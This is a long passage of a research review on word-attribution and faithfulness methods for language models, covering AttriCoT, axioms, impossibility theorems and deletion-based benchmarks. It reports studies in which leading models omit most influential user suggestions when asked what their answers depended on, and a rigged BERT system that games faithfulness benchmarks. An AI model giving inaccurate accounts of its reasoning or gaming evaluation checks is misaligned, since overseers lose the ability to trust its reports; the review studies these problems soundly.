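$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s a_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} b_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}] .$$

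The number $b_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of step $\tau$ on step $t$, and $a_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $s$ on step $t$. The logarithm is averaged per token so that long sentences don't dominate. Each run gives results for all later units at once, so a prompt and output with 50 units need only about 50 runs.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty, the surrogate then fits perfectly, and each number is a leave-one-out score. AttriCoT therefore shares the leave-one-out method's weakness with repeated information. If one step of a trace calculates 48 and the next step repeats it, removing the first will hardly affect the answer. AttriCoT can still detect the first step's indirect influence because it also scores that step's effect on the second.

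Wei and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems. They removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how much less probable the later text became. AttriCoT did better than the closest earlier method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics, it led the stronger version of that method by 3% to 19%. The researchers also asked the models to rank their own steps, and on the same school mathematics problems these rankings scored only 40% to 54% as high as AttriCoT's. The test favors AttriCoT, which uses the same kind of removal and the same probabilities, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on what models report about their own steps.

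The scores also suggest that the question's influence was high at the start of a trace, fell as the model built on its own steps, and rose again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

AttriCoT keeps the rest of the trace as written, so it does not show what the model would have written without a given step. The model might have reached the same answer another way. Methods that regenerate the rest of the trace can test this, but they require much more computation. A strong influence on the answer also does not show that a trace is complete, since every step could affect the answer while the trace omits a hint that affected it more.

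### Asking models what they used

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report such influences correctly. They added a piece of information to a question, usually a user's tentative suggestion of an answer, and told the model to end its response with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked the question four more times without it.

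A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but in at most one of four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer with it, or gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. The researchers left out the remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion and in two of the four runs without it. An omission is an influential suggestion that the model does not credit in its final answer, and a false attribution is a non-influential suggestion that it does credit. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two error rates, so always crediting the suggestion, never crediting it and guessing all score 0.50.

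The table gives results on 1,708 questions for six of the 11 leading models in the study, and for a small open model before and after the training described below.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
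| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the 11 leading models omitted between 69% and 99% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini omitted fewer, but it credited the suggestion almost as often when it had made no difference to the answer. The leading models seldom changed their answers because of a suggestion, so the omission rates are based on only 126 to 396 cases per model.

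Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to produce correct examples. It keeps the model's own reasoning and answer, corrects only the final line, and trains the model on the result. On a smaller test set, omissions by Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. When the researchers attached the corrected lines to the wrong examples, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50, so learning the format alone did not produce the gain.

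Some of the improvement could come from simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked at matching answers alone, where this rule is useless, and Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy still rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

Training the reasoning trace did not have the same effect. When the researchers instead taught Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its trace, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the trace but only 0.50 in the final answer, so the training would not have helped people who read only the answer.

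CREDIT's success also depended on which kinds of information the training covered. The full version included suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Its benefits carried over to some new kinds, such as a user's claim to be an expert, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79, but for notes in the system prompt it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. A version of the model trained only on suggestions got worse at crediting search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

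Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models can observe their own computation. A model could instead learn which questions it tends to get wrong without help and credit the suggestion for its answers to those. The traces also give some reason for doubt. They often contain a draft of the final line, and the final line contradicted the draft in 2% of such responses before training and 26% after.

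## What mathematical proofs show about word scores

For the classifier that rated "The film is not good", leave-one-out gave "good" a score of −0.30 and Shapley values gave it +0.05. Both calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic cannot show which method to use. Mathematicians handle such cases by listing properties, called axioms, that a good formula should have and proving which formulas have them. Such a proof covers every model that meets its conditions, including models not yet trained.

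### Six axioms

Write $\phi_i(f)$ for the score of feature $i$ when the target is $f$, the input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. Six axioms come up most often:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, $\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs, $\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$.
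- *Sensitivity*: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $\phi_i(f) \neq 0$.
- *Implementation invariance*: if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every input $z$, then $\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g)$, even if the two networks work differently inside.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and the two have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $x'$, then $\phi_i(f) = \phi_j(f)$.
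- *Dummy*: if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $\phi_i(f) = 0$.

The table shows which methods satisfy them when a fixed baseline stands in for missing words.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
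| LRP | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rules | No | No | Depends on the rules |
| Plain gradient, with signs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these entries follow Sarpong and Commey's comparison. Sarpong and Commey do not credit the gradient with symmetry, but the gradient has this property, because if swapping two features never changes $f$, their slopes are equal wherever their values are equal. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee completeness, and its scores in the running example lacked it.

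A word's embedding has many entries, each with its own score. Summing these scores preserves completeness, but taking their L2 norm breaks both completeness and linearity. Shapley values can also violate the dummy axiom if the replacements for missing words have to fit the context, which is why "Los" received half the credit in the earlier example even though the classifier responded only to "Angeles".

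In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. The proof starts with a game whose output is 1 if every word in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Words outside the group get a score of 0 by the dummy axiom, and the words inside it share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Any table of outputs is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes all the scores.

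In the running example, the weights of these games are the Shapley-Taylor index values: +0.40 for "good", −0.10 for "not" and −0.70 for the combination. Each word's score is its own weight plus half of the −0.70, so "good" scores 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 and "not" scores −0.10 − 0.35 = −0.45. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, not from anything in the classifier.

### Choices that the axioms leave open

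Shapley's proof takes the table of outputs as given. Someone still has to decide what the output is for a text with missing words, and other methods require similar decisions. Sarpong and Commey identify five:

| Choice | What it settles | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the output is when only some words are present | Shapley values |
| Reference | Which input the scores compare with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
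| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count, and how much | LIME, leave-one-out |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides what it passes back | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The rest of this report calls the reference the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show its effect with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), which resembles a classifier that responds only when two words occur together. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

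The choice of path also affects the scores. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the path instead raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Raising $x_2$ first gives all the credit to $x_1$. The scores add up to 1 for all three paths.

Sarpong and Commey go too far in concluding that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. If a classifier only adds up one number per word, leave-one-out and Shapley values agree exactly, provided they treat missing words the same way. Their disagreement about "good" therefore shows that, in this classifier, the effect of "good" depends on "not".

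### When scores are no better than guessing

People often use scores to predict what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness and linearity do not make such predictions reliable. Their theorem covers Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

Two functions of a single feature $t$ show the problem. Let the baseline be $t = 0$ and the input $t = 1$. The first function is $f(t) = t$. The second, $g$, rises to a peak of 2 halfway and then falls:

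$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 4t & \text{if } t \le \tfrac12, \\ 3 - 2t & \text{if } t > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. For $g$, Integrated Gradients gets this score by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second half. But when $t$ increases from 1 to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.8, so a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output. The plain gradients at the input, 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, do distinguish the two functions.

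The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviors a model shows when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value, such as rising or falling. The user has only the scores to go on and may also toss coins. Let $p_0$ be the user's chance of a correct answer on the least favorable model with the first behavior, and $p_1$ the same for the second behavior. Then, for any complete and linear method,

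$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1 .$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so the scores offer no guaranteed improvement.

For the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues build models in which only one feature matters. By linearity, they can treat that feature on its own. By completeness, its score must equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline (or the average output, if there are several baselines). They can therefore fix any behavior near the input and change the function elsewhere to give the score any value. As a result, two models can have the same score despite opposite behaviors, or different scores despite behaving identically near the input. For example, a function that equals $t$ near the input 1 but is −5 at the baseline scores 6.

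The theorem also shows that a score near zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms.

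### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to classes of models rich enough to include functions that bend as the proof requires, which covers neural networks of moderate size but not linear models. It also describes how the scores perform on the worst model in the class, even if no ordinary training run would produce that model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied less extreme cases.

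One of these was a random family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They report that at $x = 1$, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. However, their proof assumes that the baseline inputs average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. Without it the claim can fail, evidently because a baseline close to the input can make the score a good guide to the slope. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.9, the score is $0.19a - 0.1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, and their signs differ less than 1% of the time.

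Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. None of the datasets contained text.

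Text also differs from the theorem's setting because the proof assumes continuous inputs. It relies on the function being able to vary between the input and the baseline, but a word that is either present or masked has no values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, though they do not write it out. A word that can be replaced with any of 50,000 others would be such an input. A score that compares "good" with a mask would then not guarantee how the model's output changes if the writer replaces "good" with "great".

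Even with only presence and absence, the scores can mislead in the same way. Compare the running classifier with a second one:

| Words present besides "The film is" | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Shapley values are +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not" in both classifiers. But removing "good" from the full sentence raises the first classifier's probability of "positive" to 0.40 and lowers the second's to 0.05. The Shapley values therefore don't determine whether removing "good" raises or lowers the probability.

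Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. They also prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen test inputs, the chance of detecting it is

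$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and there are no false alarms. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a chance of 92%. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

This is good advice for a developer with a specific suspicion, who can test it with a counterfactual edit. It helps less when the developer doesn't know which words to test. Scores might help the developer choose where to start, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will identify the right words.

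### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns a single model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) instead consider the effect of retraining a model from a different random starting point. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, the first model may rely mainly on income and the retrained one mainly on the ratio.

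They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
- It is stable, so it is the same for every trained model $f$.
- It ranks every pair, with no ties. (They call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

To prove this, suppose that one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. A ranking without ties must put either $j$ or $k$ first, say $j$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model would put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

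The result follows almost directly from its premise, since no single order can match two opposite orders. Its importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues argue that if training treats two correlated features alike, each will rank higher half the time. In their tests on tumor data, 48% of 50 models ranked two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 one way, and 52% ranked them the other way. But correlated features must also be similarly important for their order to reverse. In a set of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs changed order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

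The choice of model can affect explanations of individual decisions. In a simulation with 25 models, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Their central theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. Checking all 305 theorems and lemmas also exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. But Lean cannot establish that an assumption is true of real models, and the researchers' numerical predictions depend on several assumptions. For models that combine many small decision trees, one verified formula predicts that the dominant feature of a pair will receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$, the predicted ratio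 is 5.26, but the measured ratio was 1.30 with trees three levels deep.

The theorem's conditions fit text only loosely. Two columns of a table may be interchangeable, but "not" and "bad" have different functions in a sentence, so there is no reason to expect each to score higher half the time. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times on film reviews and compared how much attention neighboring tokens received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this preliminary evidence rather than an extension of the theorem, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of importance.

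Another difference is that the theorem concerns importance averaged over many inputs. The same proof works for a single text if two models score its words in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for single inputs are on average at least as unstable as averaged ones, but this is not always true. Suppose one feature reliably matters more in half of the inputs and a second feature matters more in the rest. Their average importance will be almost equal, so retraining can easily reverse their order, while the ranking for each input stays the same.

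Their solution is to average the scores of about 25 models and report ties. This helps researchers learn which features are useful for a task, but it does not explain why one particular model gave a particular output, because the averages describe a group of models. When explaining a single model, a change in scores after retraining is not necessarily a fault, since the new model may work differently.

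### Scores as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju treat attribution methods as different ways of fitting a simple function $g$ to a complicated model $f$. Each method minimizes an average error,

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, z)\big],$$

and the methods differ in $\mathcal{Z}$, the set of altered inputs, and $\ell$, the measure of error. LIME openly works this way, but the description also covers methods that involve no visible fitting, such as gradients.

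The running example shows why no choice is best for every purpose. If $g$ adds up one number per word, its outputs must satisfy

$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{good}) - g(\text{not}) + g(\text{neither}) = 0 .$$

For the first classifier, the same sum is 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.70, so the errors on the four texts total at least 0.70 whatever scores a method assigns. Leave-one-out puts the whole error on the text with neither word, for which its scores imply an impossible probability of 1.20. Shapley values split the error between the two texts with one word.

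According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues proved that there is always some neighborhood where the scores do not match the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for complete and linear methods, the mismatch can occur right around the input the user asked about.

That happens because the scores depend on outputs far from the input. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, try to remove this dependence by adding random noise around the actual input in place of a distant baseline. For a set of features $S$, let $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ be the variance of the output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others receive noise. The score is

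$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \omega(|S|)\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{Var}(S)\big],$$

where $\omega$ stands for the usual Shapley weights. If fixing a feature makes the output much less variable, the feature gets a large negative score.

VARSHAP can distinguish the two functions that scored 1. With small noise of variance $s^2$ around $t = 1$, the score is $-s^2$ for $f$ and $-4s^2$ for $g$, because $g$ is twice as steep there. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply because VARSHAP's scores add up to minus the local variance rather than to $f(x) - f(x')$.

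But VARSHAP cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The functions $t$ and $2 - t$ both score $-s^2$, although one rises and the other falls, because Gajewski and colleagues chose to require that increases and decreases in the output count equally. In the running example, the score of "good" would not show whether the word counted for or against the film. The noise also suits measurements better than words, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Gajewski and colleagues report that VARSHAP outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data, but they developed it for numerical features such as patients' physiological measurements.

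### Applying a proof to one trained model

A guarantee such as completeness holds for any trained model that meets its conditions, but those conditions can be narrower than they first appear. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Lerma and Lucas that the original completeness claim for Integrated Gradients is false in general, although it holds when the model is smooth enough. When completeness holds, a developer can rely on the total of the word scores, but the way that total is divided among the words may still not answer the developer's question, as the two classifiers with identical Shapley values show.

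An impossibility theorem shows that word scores mislead for some models in a class, but not which ones. The scores do not mislead for a classifier that adds up one number per word, so someone who knows that a classifier works this way can trust its leave-one-out scores and Shapley values completely. Knowing less about the model may not be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds when the user knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

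The direct way to test a particular model is to run it on altered inputs. A long text has too many altered versions to try them all, so researchers usually start by deleting the words with the highest scores.

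## Tests that delete the highest-scored words

If an explanation names the words behind a prediction, removing those words should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures that later studies adopted. With $f$ for the probability of the predicted class, $x$ for the text and $r$ for the words that the explanation names,

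$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r) .$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

For "The film is not good", the predicted class is negative, with a probability of 0.90. Suppose the explanation is "not". Removing it lowers the probability to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80. Keeping "not" and removing "good" gives 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.30. (As before, "The film is" always stays.)

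| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| "good" | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both measures rank "not" above "good". The explanation in the last row contains both words, so it omits nothing that varies in this example, yet its comprehensiveness is half that of "not" alone. This is because removing "not" leaves a clearly positive sentence, while removing both words leaves one that could be positive or negative. High comprehensiveness can therefore reflect how misleading the remaining words are, as well as how much the removed words mattered.

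Attribution scores don't determine how many words to remove, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared LIME, the plain gradient and attention weights on seven datasets, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency on six of them. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for the gradient, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. On the e-SNLI sentence pairs, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58, worse than the 0.49 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim their measures were the best possible, and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

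### A comparison across tasks and architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared more methods on more kinds of model. The three tasks were labeling e-SNLI sentence pairs, judging film reviews and judging tweets. For each task they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighboring words, each five times from different random starting points.

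They tested LIME, sampled Shapley values and occlusion, a form of leave-one-out that replaces the word with a zero. They also tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which passes only the non-negative part of the gradient back through certain activation functions. For the three gradient-based methods, they reduced each word's vector to one score in two ways, by averaging its entries and by taking its L2 norm.

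To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scored words with mask tokens in steps of 10%, from none of the text to all of it, and recorded the model's F1 score at each step. They then calculated the area under the F1 curve. A smaller area is better because it means performance fell sooner. The table shows the main results for BERT.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
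| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |

A gradient method with the L2 norm came first in all nine combinations of task and architecture. On film reviews, however, the best results for the CNN (49.0) and BERT were almost the same as the result for random scores. The study gives only one random baseline for all three architectures, so these comparisons are rough.

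The success of gradients also depends on how they are converted into word scores. Multiplying gradient and embedding entry by entry and averaging the products ranks words exactly as the dot product does, because the average is the dot product divided by the number of entries. The standard signed version of gradient times input was therefore about as good as random scores on two tasks and worse on the third. The unsigned version did well, but it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

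Atanasova and colleagues measured four other properties:

- *Human agreement*: how highly a method ranks the words that people marked as important.
- *Confidence indication*: how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- *Rationale consistency*: whether two models with similar internal activity on a text receive similar explanations for it.
- *Dataset consistency*: whether two texts that cause similar activity in one model receive similar explanations.

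For BERT on e-SNLI, agreement with human choices was 0.62 for gradient times input with the L2 norm, 0.47 for LIME and 0.30 for random scores. But the plain gradient scored 0.41 on an untrained LSTM and 0.50 after training. An untrained network has learned nothing about the task, so much of this agreement is unrelated to how a trained model reaches its answers.

Shapley values and LIME predicted confidence best, as expected, because both measure changes in confidence. On e-SNLI examples balanced across confidence levels, predictions of BERT's confidence were off by an average of 0.16 with Shapley values and 0.26 with the plain gradient. No method was best in every case on rationale consistency, and the correlations for dataset consistency were low to moderate.

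Averaged over all five properties, a gradient method with the L2 norm came first in seven of the nine combinations and LIME in two. Sampled Shapley values also took about 330 times as much computation as the gradient for BERT on e-SNLI. On this basis, the study concluded that gradient methods did best overall. But the average gives human agreement the same weight as faithfulness, so it does not rank the methods by faithfulness alone.

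The result also conflicts with ERASER, in which LIME clearly beat the gradient on e-SNLI, with a comprehensiveness of 0.44 against 0.18. LIME lost to the gradient on the same dataset in the test by Atanasova and colleagues. Both studies used BERT, though ERASER added an LSTM on top. ERASER removed at most half of the words and measured the probability of the predicted class, whereas Atanasova and colleagues masked up to all of them and measured performance on the correct labels. Any of these differences, or the way each study turned gradient vectors into scores, could have reversed the order.

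### Unfamiliar text and circular tests

A deletion test assumes that the output changes because the model has lost information, but the output could also change because the remaining text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to both deletion tests and explanation methods that remove words. Comparing the results with those of random deletions helps, because random deletions also damage the text. But the comparison does not eliminate the problem, because removing a verb may damage a sentence more or less than removing an adjective.

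Another objection is that the test favors methods that also work by deleting words. When the explanation is a single word, its comprehensiveness is by definition its leave-one-out score. The values of 0.80 and 0.30 in the first table are the earlier leave-one-out scores with the signs reversed, because the target is now the negative class. If leave-one-out removes words in the same way as the test, no other method can beat it at finding the single word with the highest comprehensiveness. The test's bias could help explain LIME's good results in ERASER, since LIME also deletes words. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, occlusion had less of this advantage because it replaced words with zeros while the test used mask tokens.

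If the test defines a good explanation, one can skip word scores and search directly for the words that do best on it, as Hase and colleagues proposed. Their simplest method, random search, tries random sets of words and keeps the best. The paper's supplement gives results for 500 film reviews that were short enough to check every possible set. With 1,000 runs of the model for each method, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.1 percentage points and LIME reached 52.4, while the best possible value was 56.3. For sufficiency, random search matched the best possible value of −0.9, while LIME scored 2.0. The negative value means that the model was more confident on a few selected words than on the full review, the same overconfidence that input reduction exposed. Searching for high scores on the test may therefore select words that do well because the model behaves oddly on fragments.

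A model's developer can also manipulate the test scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a BERT classifier. They trained it to recognize whether an input was an ordinary text, only a text's highest-scored words, or a text with those words deleted. Ordinary texts went to the original classifier. The system returned a probability of 1 for the predicted class when given only the highest-scored words, and 0 when given a text without them. In the running example, "The film is not good" would still get a probability of 0.90, but comprehensiveness would rise from 0.80 to its maximum of 0.90.

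On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed the same. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had achieved on the original classifier. This is a serious problem for public rankings of different models by these scores, since a developer could reach the top without improving any explanations. It doesn't affect comparisons of several methods on one unmanipulated model, because the trick requires changing the model.

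### Retraining after removal

One way to address the problem of unfamiliar text is to train a new model on texts with the words already removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-scored features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has learned from examples with features missing, unfamiliar input alone no longer explains a fall in accuracy. The test takes a lot of computation because it needs new models for every method and every amount removed, and the paper reports five training runs for each case.

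Accuracy may stay the same after retraining either because the removed features were uninformative or because other features contain the same information. For example, a method may correctly find that a classifier relies on "superb" in "a superb and wonderful film". If "superb" is deleted, a retrained classifier can use "wonderful" instead, and the correct explanation will appear to have failed.

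Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with Recursive ROAR, which repeatedly masks some of the top-scored words, retrains the model and recalculates the scores. Once "superb" is masked, the next round can identify "wonderful". They tested four methods on eight datasets, with LSTM models and RoBERTa, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. This contradicts earlier evaluations, but it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to ask where a method is faithful instead of judging it faithful or unfaithful overall.

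Hsia and colleagues raise the more basic objection that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. The retrained model's accuracy shows how much information about the label remains in the texts, but the original model may never have used that information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. It advises against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, but notes that the biases may differ for text.

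### Training a model to accept masked text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by fine-tuning the model once on masked text. The same model is then used for both prediction and testing. The procedure masks the highest-scored tokens, say the top 10%, recalculates the scores, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. At each step, it also checks whether the masked text still resembles what the model was trained on. An explanation method counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it scores highest lowers performance more than masking random tokens does.

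In Hase and colleagues' supplement, training the model on texts with gaps lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on short film reviews from 52.4 to 45.8 points, and the best possible value from 56.3 to 49.3. The methods stayed in the same order. Some of the original effect may have come from the unfamiliar text, although the newly trained model could also rely on different words.

Training on masked text does not protect a test from manipulation. EVAL-X, a test for classifiers that select a passage first, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked text to predict the label from the passage. It should detect when a selector encodes the predicted label in its choice of words, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that achieved the best possible scores.

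### Keeping the amount of text constant

For models that generate text, some researchers use a "soft" test proposed by Zhao and Shan. It treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, the test keeps each word with that probability and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each word with that probability. It then calculates how far the next-token probabilities move, relative to how far they move when every embedding is zero.

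In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that methods do better on this test when they give high scores. On film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, the sufficiency test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with Integrated Gradients. Random scores came second of eight methods, at 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, probably because the model had more of the text.

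Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the $m$ scores average a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

Suppose one method gives "not" 0.9 and "good" 0.1, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.7. The first keeps 1.0 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first method's scores stay the same. Raising the second method's scores to a power of about 3.4 changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. Both methods now keep one word on average, and the order of the words is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeated this for targets from 5% to 95% and combined the results.

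The correction changed the comparison considerably. On film reviews, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency with both Llama and Mistral 7B, the second model in the study. They were also last on average over five datasets, but no method clearly led. For comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a measure of attention, had the highest average for both models.

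Grad-ELLM's lead is fragile. For one model, it averaged 0.520 and DeepLIFT 0.517. For the other, its lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM comes fourth. For each model, two or three of the eight methods averaged lower on comprehensiveness than random scores did.

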